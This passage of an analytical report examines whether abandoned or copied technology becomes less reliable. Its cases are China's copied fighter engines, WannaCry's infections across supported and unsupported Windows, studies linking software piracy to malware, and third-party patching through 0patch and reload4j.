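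This evidence is indirect, since China does not publish its engine failure rates. China may also have accepted some extra risk to stop depending on Russia. Russia still hopes to sell engines for the J-10 and brought an updated one to the 2026 show, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия покажет обновленный АЛ-31ФН для китайского «Цзянь-10»* (2026).

### Has complexity made weapons harder to copy?

Gilli and Gilli argue that copying weapons used to be a cheap way to catch up but no longer is. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Going from 300 parts to 300,000 raises the number of pairs that might interfere with each other from about 45,000 to 45 billion. Most pairs don't interfere, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has also grown, from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom to 1.7 million in the F-22 stealth fighter.

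In their view, this growth has raised two barriers. A copier now needs specialised laboratories, machine tools and test sites that ordinary industry can't provide. It also needs tacit knowledge, which is spread across large organisations. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A single defector from the F-35 project would have only a small part of that knowledge.

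Gilli and Gilli's main evidence is a comparison between two rising powers, Germany and China. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth fighter designs, and it obtained the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia. Twenty years later, Gilli and Gilli still judged the resulting J-20 inferior to the American F-22.

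The comparison doesn't isolate complexity, because the copying countries' industries also differed. Germany had some of the world's best steel and chemical companies, while China's aircraft industry in the 1990s had mostly built Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. A stronger industry might have copied the F-22 faster. Gilli and Gilli answer that even the United States would have had to spend $10 billion to restart F-22 production six years after ending it. But much of that money would probably have gone to factories and suppliers rather than to recovering lost knowledge.

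They also miscalculate how much China saved. They put the J-20 at $100 million to $120 million and the F-22 at $143 million, which is a saving of 16 to 30 percent, not the 14 to 20 percent they report.

Gilli and Gilli were partly arguing against the view, held by the political scientist Michael Horowitz among others, that specific military technologies are not hard to copy. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the same journal, in an exchange published as *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019). *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by the American research organisation MITRE, offers evidence that imitation can work. It attributes most of China's current military capabilities to a strategy of absorbing technology from elsewhere, including by theft and reverse engineering.

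Spending figures give the critics some support. According to The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026), the United States spends about $140 billion a year on military research and development, while outside estimates for China range from $20 billion to $50 billion. Copying may explain some of the difference, but so may lower wages, and China doesn't publish the real figure. *Why China Has Already Caught Up With the United States?* (Sims, Lee and Lee, 2025) is about how to measure national power, not how to copy weapons, so it is not the direct rebuttal its title suggests.

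China's progress since 2019 has weakened the more pessimistic parts of the argument. Gilli and Gilli cited experts who thought China was unlikely to narrow the engine gap soon. Five years later, *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development* (Narayanan, 2024) found that the gap had started to narrow, though China still had much to do. The advanced engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015 but has since gone into initial production.

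Gilli and Gilli argued that China could not catch up quickly and cheaply by copying, not that it was bound to fail. The WS-10's long development fits that argument, and China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015 alone.

### Do copies stay less reliable?

An unreliable first version is weak evidence that later versions will be unreliable too. Once a copier has enough engines in service, its mechanics report faults and its engineers learn which parts wear out. The copier gradually builds up the test history that the original designer never handed over.

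A larger fleet can make an engine reliable sooner, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a new engine lasts 30 hours between overhauls once the fleet has flown a total of 1,000 engine-hours, and that this interval grows by 30 percent each time the total doubles. Reaching 400 hours between overhauls takes about ten doublings, or roughly a million engine-hours. If each engine runs for 200 hours a year, a fleet of 400 engines reaches that total in about 13 years, while a fleet of 40 needs about 128. Small countries that copy an engine may therefore be stuck with an unreliable one, while China could keep improving the WS-10.

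A copied engine that matches the original may still lag behind the best foreign engines. Most Russian fighter engines in use are comparable to American engines of the Cold War, especially in reliability and service life, according to CSIS's *Powering Proliferation*, so matching them would not put China on par with the United States. 19FortyFive's *China’s 6th-Gen Fighters Have a Problem* reports that a GE Aerospace executive thinks China is catching up fast, but that its engines still fall well short of American standards for reliability and time between overhauls.

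One reason may be the lack of a large civilian engine industry. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* points out that Western military engines have depended since the 1970s on suppliers sustained by airline business. Airliners fly far more hours than fighters, so those suppliers also get many more chances to see what breaks.

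## Did WannaCry hit software that its maker had abandoned?

WannaCry mostly hit software that Microsoft still supported. It was a malicious program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom in bitcoin, and it could spread across a network without anybody clicking on anything. Most of the computers it infected in May 2017 ran Windows 7, and their owners could have installed a free patch two months earlier, although many early reports blamed its success on Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014.

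Software doesn't wear out the way brakes and engines do, so a user who loses the maker's support mainly loses patches. WannaCry is a test of how much losing patches matters, because supported and unsupported versions of Windows had the same security flaw.

### From the patch to the outbreak

The flaw that WannaCry used was in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017) describes a trivial programming mistake, in which Windows stored a 32-bit number in 16 bits and miscalculated a size. An attacker could then send more data than the reserved memory could hold and put commands in the excess. The US National Security Agency had a tool for doing this, called EternalBlue, which somebody stole.

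Microsoft learned of the theft around January 2017 and released a patch for supported versions of Windows on 14 March. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. WannaCry, which used it, appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. Europol estimated that within a day it had infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries, according to *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* by the English health service's information chief (Smart, 2018).

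That evening Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, registered an internet domain that WannaCry tried to contact. Each copy of the program checked for the domain when it started, and stopped if it got an answer. Hutchins did not realise at first that registering the domain would stop the program. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) suggests that the check was a botched attempt to avoid analysis by researchers. Microsoft released free patches for XP and two other old systems that day, a step that its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) called "highly unusual".

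Registering the domain prevented much damage but did not fix the vulnerability. Over roughly two weeks, Kryptos Logic recorded about 727,000 internet addresses probably used by victims. One organisation was first infected on 18 May, and by 25 May its computers had contacted the domain almost 150,000 times.

### Which versions of Windows did it infect?

The Russian security company Kaspersky found that 98.4 percent of the WannaCry attacks its software detected were on Windows 7. Its research director, Costin Raiu, told Computerworld that the company had seen fewer than a dozen cases on XP, most of which looked like testers infecting their own machines.

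BitSight, which rates organisations' security, examined 160,000 infected computers for a Reuters report carried by Malaysiakini and found a lower share running Windows 7. The table compares both results with each version's share of all Windows computers in April 2017, as estimated by the analytics company Net Applications.

| Version | Microsoft's support in May 2017 | Share of Windows computers | Kaspersky's detections | BitSight's infections |
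|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 7 | Free patches | 53% | 98.4% | 67% |
| Windows 10 | Free patches | 29% | Under 2% | 15% |
| Windows XP | Patches for paying customers only | 8% | Fewer than 12 cases | Part of the remaining 18% |

Kaspersky counted attacks that its software had blocked, so these computers were not infected. Its figures also leave out computers with another company's antivirus software or none. Neglected computers are probably more likely both to lack antivirus software and to run an old version of Windows, so Kaspersky may have missed some XP cases.

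BitSight's figure of 15 percent for Windows 10 is surprisingly high, because Microsoft said the attack did not target that version and Kryptos Logic reported that EternalBlue did not work on it. Many computers can share one internet address, so BitSight may have matched some infections to the wrong machine. Even in its data, unsupported versions account for at most 18 percent of the infected computers.

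### Why did XP machines rarely spread it?

XP computers usually crashed before WannaCry could infect them. Kryptos Logic showed this by infecting one computer and connecting it to clean ones that lacked the patch. The Windows 7 computer was infected after several attempts. One XP computer was not infected, and another, with a later version of XP, crashed at random. EternalBlue works by corrupting memory, which sometimes fails, and WannaCry stopped trying an address after five attempts.

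The researchers then made the attack easier by installing DoublePulsar, the backdoor that EternalBlue normally installs, on each test computer. WannaCry infected the Windows 7 machine, which began attacking others, but the XP machines kept crashing and restarting.

XP's users were lucky. When the researchers ran WannaCry directly on an XP machine, it encrypted the files as usual. Raiu thought the attackers had concentrated on Windows 7 because it was the most common version, and that Microsoft patched XP because it feared someone would adapt the exploit. An old system may therefore be safer once few people use it, but only until an attacker decides to target it.

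Infection counts also leave out some of the harm to XP users. Kryptos Logic thought WannaCry had probably caused many unexplained crashes, and a hospital can't use a computer that keeps restarting, even if its files are intact.

### Three reasons a patch can be missing

A computer may lack a patch because nobody has written one, because the user cannot get it, or because the user has not installed it.

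| Why the patch is missing | Example | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has written it | A hole found after the maker has closed down | Someone who can write a patch |
| The user cannot get it | XP without a support contract, before 12 May 2017 | Money, or a change in the maker's policy |
| The user has not installed it | Windows 7 after 14 March 2017 | Time, staff and testing |

Microsoft had already written a patch for XP when WannaCry struck. The Register examined the emergency patches and found that Microsoft had built and signed them on 11 and 13 February, the same week as those for supported versions. Customers who paid for "custom support" had apparently received them months before everyone else, who had to wait until the attack was under way.

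Microsoft had a motive to limit access to its patches, since free ones would have given people less reason to leave a 16-year-old system. It told AFP that it would rather companies upgraded than paid for custom support (The Jakarta Post, 2017). But giving out a finished patch would have cost little extra.

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) could have had the XP patch early. According to The Register, Microsoft's contract with the NHS set a price of $200 per computer for the first year after support ended, $400 for the second and $800 for the third. The government cancelled the contract after one year to save money, which is the main reason individual hospitals couldn't get the patch. Staying covered until the spring of 2017 would have cost another $1,200 per computer, enough to buy a new one.

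### What went wrong in the health service?

WannaCry infected 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, along with 595 family doctors' practices. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that another 46 trusts suffered disruption without reporting an infection, often because they had shut down systems as a precaution. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, and five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

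Most infected devices ran Windows 7 without the March patch. More than 90 percent of NHS devices used Windows 7, and only about 5 percent still used XP. Smart concluded that this was "not an attack on unsupported software". None of the 80 affected trusts had applied the patch, although NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had sent alerts in March and April. The agency could not order the trusts to act. It had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and all had failed.

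Organisations could install the patch quickly and without Microsoft's engineers. By the evening of 14 May, two days after the outbreak, 44 percent of doctors' practices had the necessary patches. But the NHS was not unusually slow by the standards of the time. WannaCry struck two months after the patch was released, and a 2017 Verizon survey, cited by Reuters, found that it took three months for half of organisations to install a major patch.

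Some organisations delay patches because they fear interrupting important work or don't have enough staff. The auditors found that infected trusts tended to be large, and some trusts said it was hard to combine computer systems after a merger. The auditors found no clear link between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership. Inspectors had rated leadership "inadequate" at four of the 34 infected trusts (12 percent), compared with 7 percent of the others. Four trusts are too few to prove much, and the inspectors had not looked closely at computer security.

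Medical equipment was a harder problem. Some MRI scanners had XP built into them, and hospitals relied on the scanner companies to update it. According to NHS officials, those companies often gave poor support. A hospital without good support could not fix its scanner even after Microsoft made the XP patch public. WannaCry affected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the total, and hospitals disconnected others to protect them.

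The end of support for XP therefore did some harm in the NHS, though much less than the failure to install available patches. Smart reports that a minority of the infected devices ran XP, which is hard to reconcile with Raiu's claim that there were no real XP infections. Staff may have counted crashed machines as infected, or WannaCry may have reached a few XP devices in some other way. Trusts could also have protected themselves without any patch, by tightening their firewalls or isolating old equipment from the network.

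### Did piracy explain the damage in China and Russia?

China had 30 percent of the infected internet addresses, Russia 20 percent, the United States 7 percent, and Britain, France and Germany 2 percent each, according to figures that Kryptos Logic gave Reuters. China's emergency response centre had found a higher share on 14 May, with about 18,000 of 35,000 infected addresses in China, according to Global Voices' *Why is China Home to Half of the Computers Infected With WannaCry*.

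One popular explanation was pirated software. *China's fondness for pirated software raises risks in attack* (Mcdonald, 2017) cites an industry estimate that 70 percent of computers in China ran unlicensed software, compared with 18 to 22 percent in the United States, Japan, Germany and Britain. Zhao Boyu, a network engineer in Beijing, told Mcdonald that pirated copies of Windows could not use Microsoft's patch service and that most Chinese victims were unlicensed users. Mcdonald does not report how many victims had unlicensed copies.

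Microsoft's stated policy contradicts Zhao's first claim. In *About Genuine Windows*, Microsoft promises critical security updates even for non-genuine copies. That undated page covers only Windows 10 and 11, but the policy is older. In *Microsoft Permits Pirated Software to Receive Security Patches*, Schneier welcomed an earlier decision to exempt security patches from licence checks. GamesBeat's *Microsoft says free Windows 10 upgrades for pirates will be ‘non-genuine’* quotes a similar promise made before Windows 10 launched. So a pirated copy of Windows 7 could probably have received the March patch.

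Many owners may have turned updates off. In 2008 Microsoft gave users of pirated copies in China a reason to do so, with an anti-piracy update that turned their desktops black every hour. CBS News' *Microsoft Anti-Piracy Tool Angers Chinese* reported that people could avoid it by disabling automatic updates, but might then miss security fixes. Jeff Williams, a Microsoft manager, later argued that people in countries with a lot of piracy were wary of patches, according to Infopackets' *Malware Rates linked to Windows Piracy*, though some analysts were unconvinced. If he was right, the patches missing from pirated computers were mostly ones that users had chosen not to install.

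China's losses also had causes unrelated to piracy. Most Chinese internet providers blocked the network port that WannaCry used, but many universities, police offices and petrol stations had left it open. China also had 730 million people online, more than any other country, so even an average infection rate would have meant many victims.

It is also unclear how badly Chinese institutions suffered. The security company Qihoo 360 counted more than 4,300 infected educational institutions, while the education ministry's network admitted infections at 66 of 1,600 universities, according to the journalist Chen. Qihoo's count may include schools and research institutes, which would explain part of the gap.

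The evidence from Russia is even weaker. Investigators there blamed pirated software, but Reuters found no evidence that any of the infected Russian companies used it, according to Daily Sabah (2017). Piracy probably added to the damage in China, but national totals can't show by how much, because they don't separate licensed computers from unlicensed ones.

### Windows 10 after October 2025

Microsoft ended routine support for Windows 10 in October 2025, but some computers running it can still get patches. Microsoft offers extended security updates, and an outside company, 0patch, writes its own fixes for the last version of Windows 10. A raw count of infected Windows 10 computers would therefore be little help in measuring the effect of losing support, because it would include computers that still receive patches.

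A fair test would compare unsupported Windows 10 computers with supported ones whose owners are equally careful. WannaCry shows why that is difficult. About two years after the outbreak, Sophos, a security company, warned that any computer still catching new variants had very likely gone without patches the whole time. Losing Microsoft's support would make little difference to an owner like that, but it would matter more to a careful owner who installs every patch.

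XP is also a poor guide to how Windows 10 will fare. By the time of WannaCry, XP had been out of support for three years and ran on only 8 percent of Windows computers, so attackers had little reason to make their program work on it. They will have more reason to target Windows 10 while it is still common.

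## Do pirated copies of software get infected more often?

Countries where more people use pirated software have more infected computers, and piracy is probably one of the causes. Nobody knows how much it raises the risk for a single computer, because none of the main studies compared pirated and licensed copies of the same program on otherwise similar machines.

### The Conficker study

The best evidence comes from a worm called Conficker, which began spreading in November 2008 through a hole in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. Like WannaCry, it moved from computer to computer by itself. A later version also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. In January 2009 a third of all machines still lacked the patch.

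*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used an unusually complete record of Conficker infections. Every day, each infected computer tried to contact 250 newly generated internet domains to get instructions. Security researchers worked out how Conficker generated the domains, took control of them and logged every computer that made contact. The attackers soon lost control of most of the infected machines, but the machines kept trying to connect, and the logs run from February 2009 to September 2014.

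The researchers counted the average number of internet addresses per hour in each of 62 countries, because a raw count would have been misleading. In Germany, for example, a home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, so one infected computer could look like seven in a week. They divided the hourly average by the number of broadband subscribers and found each country's peak, which usually came around the end of 2010. The highest peaks were over 1 percent of subscribers and the lowest 0.01 percent. They then divided each peak by the share of computers running Windows XP or Vista, the main versions that Conficker could infect.

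They then tried to explain the remaining differences with two national measures. One was the piracy rate, meaning the share of installed software that is unlicensed, as estimated by the Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group. The other was a United Nations index of technological development, which covers internet access, use and skills. The result was:

log(peak infections per vulnerable computer) = constant + 1.7 × piracy − 0.78 × technological development

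A standard deviation measures how far countries typically lie from the average. One unit of piracy in this equation is two standard deviations, the gap between a country one standard deviation below the average and a country one above it. Because the left side is a logarithm, raising the constant e (about 2.72) to a coefficient gives the factor that multiplies the peak. For piracy, e to the power 1.7 is 5.5, so the high-piracy country had a peak 5.5 times as high as an equally developed low-piracy one. Low technological development multiplied the peak by 2.2.

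If infections peaked at one per 1,000 vulnerable computers in a highly developed country with little piracy, the equation predicts a peak of 5.5 per 1,000 in an equally developed country with a lot of piracy, and about 12 per 1,000 in a country with a lot of piracy and low development. Based on the standard errors, high piracy could multiply the peak by roughly 3 to 9, and low development by roughly 1.3 to 3.7.

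Together, a country's piracy rate and development score explained 78 percent of the variation in peaks between countries, so someone who knew both could have predicted a country's peak fairly well. This doesn't mean that piracy caused 78 percent of the infections.

The piracy rate is also a crude measure. According to eWeek's *Software Piracy Costs $59B in Lost Revenue, May Be Even Higher*, BSA found that the most common kind of piracy was an organisation buying one licence and installing the program on several computers. Those copies come from the maker and contain no hidden malware. A high piracy rate may therefore partly reflect tight budgets or weak law enforcement, which could lead to infections in other ways. Asghari and colleagues name no funder, but they relied on BSA's figures.

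### Is piracy just a sign of poverty?

Poor countries tend to have more piracy, and they also have other reasons for infections, such as slow connections and fewer trained technicians. *Infringing Nations* (Kigerl, 2013) reports that national income was by far the most common predictor of piracy rates in earlier research. This makes it hard to separate the effect of piracy from the effects of poverty when comparing countries' infection rates. Comparisons of countries' air accident rates have the same problem.

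Several other studies have compared countries, and they disagree about piracy. *Unlicensed Software and Cybersecurity Threats* (Gantz, Soper and colleagues, 2015) was written for the market research company IDC. *An Empirical Study of Global Malware Encounters* (Mezzour, Carley and Carley, 2015) and *The Global Cyber-Vulnerability Report* (Subrahmanian, Ovelgonne and colleagues, 2015) both used records from customers of the antivirus company Symantec. *National-level risk assessment* (Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues, 2016) reviewed those two studies and analysed data from Microsoft.

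| Study | What it counted | Countries | Finding on piracy | Money and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Conficker infections | 62 | Strong link, allowing for technological development | No funder named |
| Gantz and colleagues | Computers that detected malware | 81 | Strong link, allowing for nothing else | BSA paid |
| Mezzour and colleagues | Malware that Symantec detected | Worldwide | Main factor, especially in poor countries | Symantec supplied data |
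| Subrahmanian and colleagues | Attacks that Symantec detected | 44 | No significant link, allowing for income | Symantec supplied data |
| Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues | Infections on computers without antivirus protection | 186 | Used only in a side test | Microsoft supplied data and support |

The IDC study is the weakest on this question. It found a correlation of 0.79 between piracy and malware, where 1 is a perfect match. It also presented a "predictive model" that explained 62 percent of the variation, but the model has only one predictor, so that figure is the square of the correlation and adds no new evidence. The study's data also show large exceptions. Nigeria and Pakistan had similar piracy rates (81 and 85 percent), but 21 percent of Nigerian computers detected malware in an average quarter, compared with 50 percent in Pakistan.

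Mezzour and colleagues did allow for income, along with internet bandwidth, browsing habits, security expertise and military alliances. Piracy had the strongest link with the number of viruses that computers encountered, though the link was weaker in richer countries.

Subrahmanian and colleagues studied more than four million computers a year in 2010 and 2011. Attacks were generally less common in richer countries, though South Korea was an exception, with 91 percent of its computers attacked in 2011. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues report that piracy was no longer significant once the analysis included income and the kinds of programs on people's computers.

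The choice of countries may explain part of the disagreement. The sample of 44 countries left out many developing countries, where Mezzour and colleagues found piracy mattered most. The analysis also controlled for the share of programs that users had downloaded. People often download pirated programs, so controlling for downloads may have hidden some of piracy's effect.

Both Symantec studies also counted attacks that the antivirus software detected, many of which did no harm. If pirated copies are dangerous mainly because they lack patches, these counts could miss the danger. An unpatched computer may face as many attacks as a patched one, but more of them will succeed. This may be one reason piracy looks so important in the Conficker study, which counted infections.

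Controlling for income may not be enough either. Athey and Stern (2013), in *The Nature and Incidence of Software Piracy*, found that income no longer explained Windows piracy once they controlled for a country's institutions and broadband. If weak institutions lead to both piracy and poor security, a study that controls only for income will still overestimate piracy's effect on infections. Athey disclosed a long-term consulting relationship with Microsoft.

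Adding more measures makes their effects hard to separate, because the measures overlap so much. In *Macroeconomic Analysis of Malware*, a study funded by the US National Science Foundation, Garg and Camp tested nine national measures, including income, internet use and quality of government. Each was clearly correlated with infections on its own. When they put all nine into one equation, none was statistically significant, although together they explained almost half the variation in infections.

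### Why country averages can't settle the question

Even a perfect comparison of countries would not show whether the pirated computers were the infected ones. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues warn against the "ecological fallacy", the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. A hypothetical example with 1,000 computers in each of two countries shows how it could happen:

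| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Infected computers with pirated Windows | 2 of 200 (1%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Infected computers with licensed Windows | 8 of 800 (1%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| All infected computers | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

Country B has four times as much piracy as Country A and five times as many infections. But within each country, pirated and licensed computers are equally likely to be infected. Something else, such as poor technical support, makes every computer in Country B less safe.

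With a worm, it is also possible to underestimate the effect of piracy, because unpatched pirated computers can infect licensed ones nearby, especially through shared folders and USB sticks. Piracy would then be causing infections even if pirated and licensed computers within a country had similar infection rates.

Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues used data from Microsoft's malware removal tool, and one of the co-authors worked for Microsoft. They looked at computers without active antivirus software between June and September 2014. The infection rate was 3 percent in Japan and 64 percent in Ethiopia. Countries where more people used antivirus software, had more years of schooling or had more international bandwidth tended to have lower rates.

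The study included piracy only to see whether it explained the link between the size of a country's economy and its infection rate. It did not, but this is little evidence either way about whether piracy itself causes infections. The sample was also poorly suited to answering that question, because the removal tool normally arrives through Windows Update and the study probably missed many of the people who had turned updates off.

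### Updates that users turn off

Piracy could lead to infection because users turn off updates, because someone has hidden malware in the copy, or because people who use pirated software take more risks. Only the missing updates are a form of lost support. Hidden malware is more like a defect in a counterfeit aircraft part, and risky habits are a weakness of the user.

Asghari and colleagues say that people with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the copy. They then miss the security updates that Microsoft offers even for pirated copies.

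Conficker fits this explanation well. It used a hole that Microsoft had already patched, and turning off updates also stopped Windows from automatically receiving the removal tool. But the Conficker logs do not record which computers had updates turned off. Checking the infected computers would not have shown whether updates were off before the infection, because Conficker itself disabled Windows updates.

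Other evidence suggests that missing updates are only part of the explanation. Belarus had a piracy rate of 86 percent in 2013 and a high Conficker peak, but infections there then declined faster than in any of the other 61 countries. If most pirates had gone without updates, the infections should have lasted longer. Many licensed users also neglect updates. Gantz and colleagues cite research in which more than 40 percent of consumers did not routinely install security updates.

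### Malware hidden in the copy

*Malware in Pirated Software*, by Kumar, Madhavan and colleagues, describes how researchers based in Singapore bought computers from small shops in 11 countries in late 2013 and early 2014 to test for hidden malware. The buyers posed as ordinary customers and did not ask for pirated software, but sellers often offered it to close the sale. The researchers copied the hard disks of 194 new computers and scanned each copy with five antivirus programs. They found malware on 63 percent of the computers before anyone had used them.

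The rate ranged from all 11 computers bought in Mexico to about a third of those from Turkey and the United States. These differences are only a rough guide because no more than 20 computers came from each country.

*Unveiling the Connection Between Malware and Pirated Software in Southeast Asian Countries* (Iqbal, Aman and colleagues, 2024) compared several sources of pirated software by examining about 750 programs with seven antivirus products.

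| Source of the pirated programs | When obtained | Malware found per 100 programs |
|---|---|---|
| 165 discs | Late 2015 to early 2016 | 117 |
| 90 new computers | Late 2015 to early 2016 | 96 |
| 300 downloads | Third quarter of 2022 | 26 |

One program can contain several kinds of malware, so these figures are not the percentage of programs infected. The researchers collected the downloads more than six years after the discs, so the date as well as the source may explain why the downloads look much safer. Installing the pirated programs also tended to weaken the computer's firewall and the Windows feature that asks for permission before making important changes. That could make later infections easier even if the copy contained no malware.

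The main result depends heavily on which antivirus product was used. The most sensitive one found 132 pieces of malware per 100 samples, and the least sensitive found 30. Some detections may also have been the piracy tools themselves. "Hacktools" were among the most common finds in the earlier test, and antivirus companies often use that label for programs that bypass a licence check. Such a program may be illegal to use but do nothing else to the computer.

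Microsoft was involved in much of this research. According to SecurityWeek, it sponsored a test by IDC and the National University of Singapore that found malware on 61 percent of 203 computers from 11 countries. These were probably mostly the same computers that Kumar and colleagues examined. The Nation Thailand's *Cyber criminals are targeting users in Thailand* (2017) describes another Singapore study that Microsoft commissioned, with 90 new computers and 165 discs. Those numbers match the older samples in the 2024 paper, which probably came from this study.

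Microsoft earns money when people buy licences instead of pirating its products, so it had a reason to want alarming results. The more serious weakness is that neither Singapore paper included a comparison group of similar computers with licensed software, bought from the same shops. A careless shopkeeper with an infected USB stick might have infected those as well.

Criminals do plant malware in pirated software, however. Gantz and colleagues describe the Citadel network, which controlled five million computers in 90 countries. Its operators built it partly by selling pirated copies of Windows that already contained their malware. Other criminals use piracy only as bait. TechRadar's *Pakistani-based malware empire 'punished' software pirates with infostealers* reports on a group that made millions of dollars over five years by spreading password-stealing malware disguised as cracked software.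 The group manipulated search results so that people looking for pirated programs would find its files.

### Do pirates take more risks?

People who use pirated software may also be less careful in general. The closest evidence comes from Telang's *Does Online Piracy make Computers Insecure?*, which followed 253 home computer users in Pittsburgh during 2016. Software on their computers recorded the websites they visited and the files they downloaded, and Telang then checked the files for malware. The study measured time spent on websites that offer pirated content such as films and music, so it is only indirect evidence about pirated programs.

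The 174 people who visited piracy sites spent more than three times as long online as the 79 who did not, so comparing the two groups directly would have been unfair. Telang instead compared each person's behavior and infections across different months. This removes the effect of lasting habits, because someone who is always careless will be careless both in months with a lot of piracy and in months with little.

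Telang reports that doubling the time spent on piracy sites was associated with about 20 percent more malware. The coefficients imply about 15 percent, because the model uses the natural logarithm of time, and doubling a number raises its natural logarithm by 0.69 rather than 1. The average user picked up about one malware file every four months, so a 15 percent increase would mean roughly one extra file every two years.

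The same person tended to pick up more malware in months with more piracy, which suggests that a difference between people who take more risks and those who take fewer does not fully explain the link. People may still have changed their behaviour in other ways during those months, though Telang accounted for time spent on many other kinds of sites. Visitors to piracy sites did not seem to offset the danger by being more careful, since they were no more likely than other users to have antivirus software.

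The US National Security Agency funded the work through a contract, and Telang also thanks the Initiative of Digital Entertainment Analytics for its support. The estimate is much less dramatic than some from the entertainment industry. The Alliance for Creativity and Entertainment (2025), an anti-piracy coalition, published a study of Southeast Asia that put the risk on some piracy sites at up to 65 times that on mainstream ones. Both estimates could be right, because even a very dangerous site can add little to a person's total risk if they rarely visit it.

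## When can users maintain abandoned technology themselves?

Users can often maintain abandoned technology themselves if it is common and mistakes are easy to undo. Programmers fixed six known security holes in an abandoned software library within 18 days of starting work. But a restored British bomber stopped flying in 2015 when three companies withdrew their engineering support, even though its owner still had money and spare parts.

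### Unofficial patches for Windows

ACROS Security's 0patch service writes patches for versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supports. It has patched Windows 7 since 2020 and plans to continue until January 2027, according to BornCity's *Windows 7/Server 2008 R2*. Kolšek's *Welcome to your new family, Windows 10!* (2025) lists subscriptions at €25 or €35 per computer per year. Microsoft charges businesses $427 per computer for three years of extended updates to Windows 10.

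0patch's programmers fix flaws in Windows without its source code. They need a file or small program that triggers the flaw, so they can see which instructions go wrong. They then correct those instructions in the computer's memory, without changing Microsoft's files.

The correction can be very small. 0patch's *Micropatches released for Windows Netlogon Remote Code Execution Vulnerability (CVE-2026-41089)* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker crash a Windows server by sending an overlong user name. The code confused bytes with two-byte characters, so it accepted names twice as long as it should have. The fix is a single instruction that halves the maximum length.

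0patch lists nine patches for the final version of Windows 10 between 30 October 2025 and 25 May 2026. For five of them, its blog also gives the month of Microsoft's own patch. Microsoft normally releases patches on the second Tuesday of the month, which gives these delays:

| What the flaw let an attacker do | Microsoft's patch | 0patch's patch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a computer from an ordinary account, through file storage | 10 February | 31 March | 49 days |
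| Run a remote program without the usual warning | 10 February | 14 April | 63 days |
| Gain extra powers through the accessibility settings | 10 March | 18 May | 69 days |
| Make a computer try to log in to the attacker's server | 10 March | 25 May | 76 days |
| Take over a computer from an ordinary account, through error reporting | 13 January | 17 April | 94 days |

Four of these delays are longer than the 59 days between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry. Attackers were already using the flaw with the 63-day delay. Much of the delay probably comes from waiting for a test case, which researchers often publish only after Microsoft releases its patch.

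When a flaw becomes public before an official fix exists, 0patch can also release a patch sooner than Microsoft. Kolšek's *Long Live Windows 10... With 0patch* (2024) puts 0patch's average lead in such cases at 49 days. In July 2026, 0patch released a free patch for a Windows 11 flaw called LegacyHive while Microsoft was still investigating (Claessens, *Windows 11*, 2026).

But 0patch fixes only a small share of flaws. Its nine patches covered 11 flaws in seven months. Microsoft's last free update for Windows 10 alone fixed 172, according to TechRadar's *Windows 10's final patch fixes a bewildering number of security flaws*. Kolšek argues that many of Microsoft's patches fix flaws that only Microsoft and the researchers who found them understand, and that attackers almost never use those flaws.

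The server flaw shows a weakness in that argument. Microsoft found it internally, but within two weeks a company called Aretiq AI had studied the official patch and worked out how to exploit the flaw. Aretiq shared its work with 0patch. An attacker could work out an exploit the same way and tell nobody, which would leave 0patch without a test case.

0patch still relies on Microsoft's work. Several of its patches make the same change that Microsoft made to newer versions of Windows. If Microsoft abandoned every version, 0patch would have to find and fix many more flaws by itself.

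### reload4j

Log4j is a library, or reusable piece of code, that Java applications use to record what they are doing. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts volunteer projects, released the last version of Log4j 1 in 2012 and declared its end of life in August 2015. In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the newer Log4j 2, and some users asked Apache to revive Log4j 1.

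The Apache Software Foundation refused, explaining in *Apache Log4j 1* that few people had been interested in the old code and that its volunteers would have to check every patch and support the result. But it kept the source code public, under a licence that let anyone else continue the work.

Ceki Gülcü, the original author of Log4j 1, did that. QOS.ch's *reload4j project* describes his version as a fork (a separately maintained copy) that existing programs can use without changes to their own code. Work on it began on 6 January 2022. The release dates in the table come from QOS.ch's *reload4j news*, and the dates the flaws became public come from Freitag's *Log4j 1.x Vulnerability Mitigation Guide*.

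| Feature with the flaw | Flaw published | Fixed in reload4j | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving logs over a network | 20 December 2019 | 12 January 2022 | 754 days |
| Sending logs by email | 27 April 2020 | 24 January 2022 | 637 days |
| Sending logs to a messaging service | 14 December 2021 | 12 January 2022 | 29 days |
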